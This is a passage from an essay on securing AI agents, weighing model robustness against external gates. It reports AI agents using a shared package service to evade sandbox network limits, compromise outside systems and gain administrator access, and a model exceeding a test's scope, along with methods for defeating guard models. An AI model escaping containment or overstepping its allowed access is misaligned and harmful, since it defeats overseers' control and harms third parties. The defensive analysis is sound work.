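OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that learned by self-play, a method in which models improve by competing (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It built the attacker partly because its latest models already scored near the maximum on common tests. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, the kind that reaches an invoice agent (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). By October,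 GPT-6 Sol was failing on 2.87% of indirect attacks (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026).

Controls outside the model take engineering time and can block useful work. For an agent that reads the open web and can do little damage, a robust model may well be a better choice than a strict labeling system that blocks half the agent's tasks.

For an agent that can move money, these rates are still too high without other controls. If each of 100 attacks had an independent 2.87% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time.

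Most real attacks are probably weaker than OpenAI's, and, as TechRepublic notes, the rates describe attempts in test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. But an attacker can easily send 100 emails. Every attack on Opus 5 failed in the 129 browser scenarios, but if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

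New tests also keep finding attacks that older ones missed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* measures attacks on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The company, which sells AI security products, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. These include Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other benchmark it knows of had successfully attacked. Attackers can also get past a second model added as a guard. Work cited in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* found that they can optimise one piece of text against the agent and another against the guard, then combine the two.

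Better training also cannot enable a model to tell from the email alone whether Northgate has really changed banks, but a phone call to a known number can confirm it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the related point that natural-language instructions depend on context, so a firm that leaves authorisation to the model's reading of them has no fixed statement of what it permits.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, advises against relying on detection alone and values limits outside the agent's reasoning that no text can override. It also expects that such limits may not balance security and usefulness well enough by themselves, so it suggests adding classifiers that flag attacks. The study of gates and detectors supports using both, because the gate put a firm bound on the damage and the detector stopped attacks within that bound.

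### Can outside controls hold a capable model?

The opposite objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever program confines it. Some recent incidents give it force.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents ran in separate sandboxes that restricted their network access. No outside attacker directed them, but they used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with one another and get around the network restrictions. They then compromised Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

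The paper traces this to particular mistakes in the containment. The package service was another confused deputy because it could make internet requests on an agent's behalf, so blocking the agents' direct connections still left them a route out. It also let agents write data that other agents could read, which connected runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The paper concludes that the incident shows containment must also cover shared services and indirect routes, not that containment is useless. That is fair but only slightly reassuring, because skilled engineers built this system and the agents found the gap before they did.

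In a second incident, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs are limited evidence about containment, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and the safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release were off. They do show what a capable model may do with access it already has, which is a reason to grant less access.

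Newer models may try to escape sandboxes less often. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 has a lower tendency to escape them in controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). The release also improved the model's ability to find software flaws. A lower tendency to escape protects at the model level, but it does not make the sandbox stronger against a model that does try.

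How well a control holds also depends on how much of it the agent can reach. An agent that runs arbitrary code in a sandbox can probe an operating system, shared services and network equipment. The invoice agent can send the gate only a supplier, an order, an account and an amount, so the gate is much easier to check than a program that accepts any command. A more capable model is no better at forging a signature under a sound scheme without the private key, though it might find a way to steal the key or mislead the person who holds it.

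A more capable attacker is better at finding the harm that the rules allow. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a persistent attacker succeeded against the task-bound gate on one of the 13 tasks, and a fully compromised agent that tried everything succeeded on three. The fully compromised agent still carried out no severe action, because the rules allowed none.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives another reason to prefer explicit rules even when they are imperfect. If an operator removes a permission and enforcement still works correctly, everything the old rules blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model does not guarantee this, since fixing one weakness may introduce another.

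The paper also recommends that designers treat the agent as a possible attacker of the gate. For the invoice firm, this means keeping the gate, its rules and the supplier records on machines where the agent cannot run code, and giving the agent no shell, since it does not need one to pay invoices. A robust model still helps, because an agent that rarely tries to get around the gate will rarely find the mistakes left in it.
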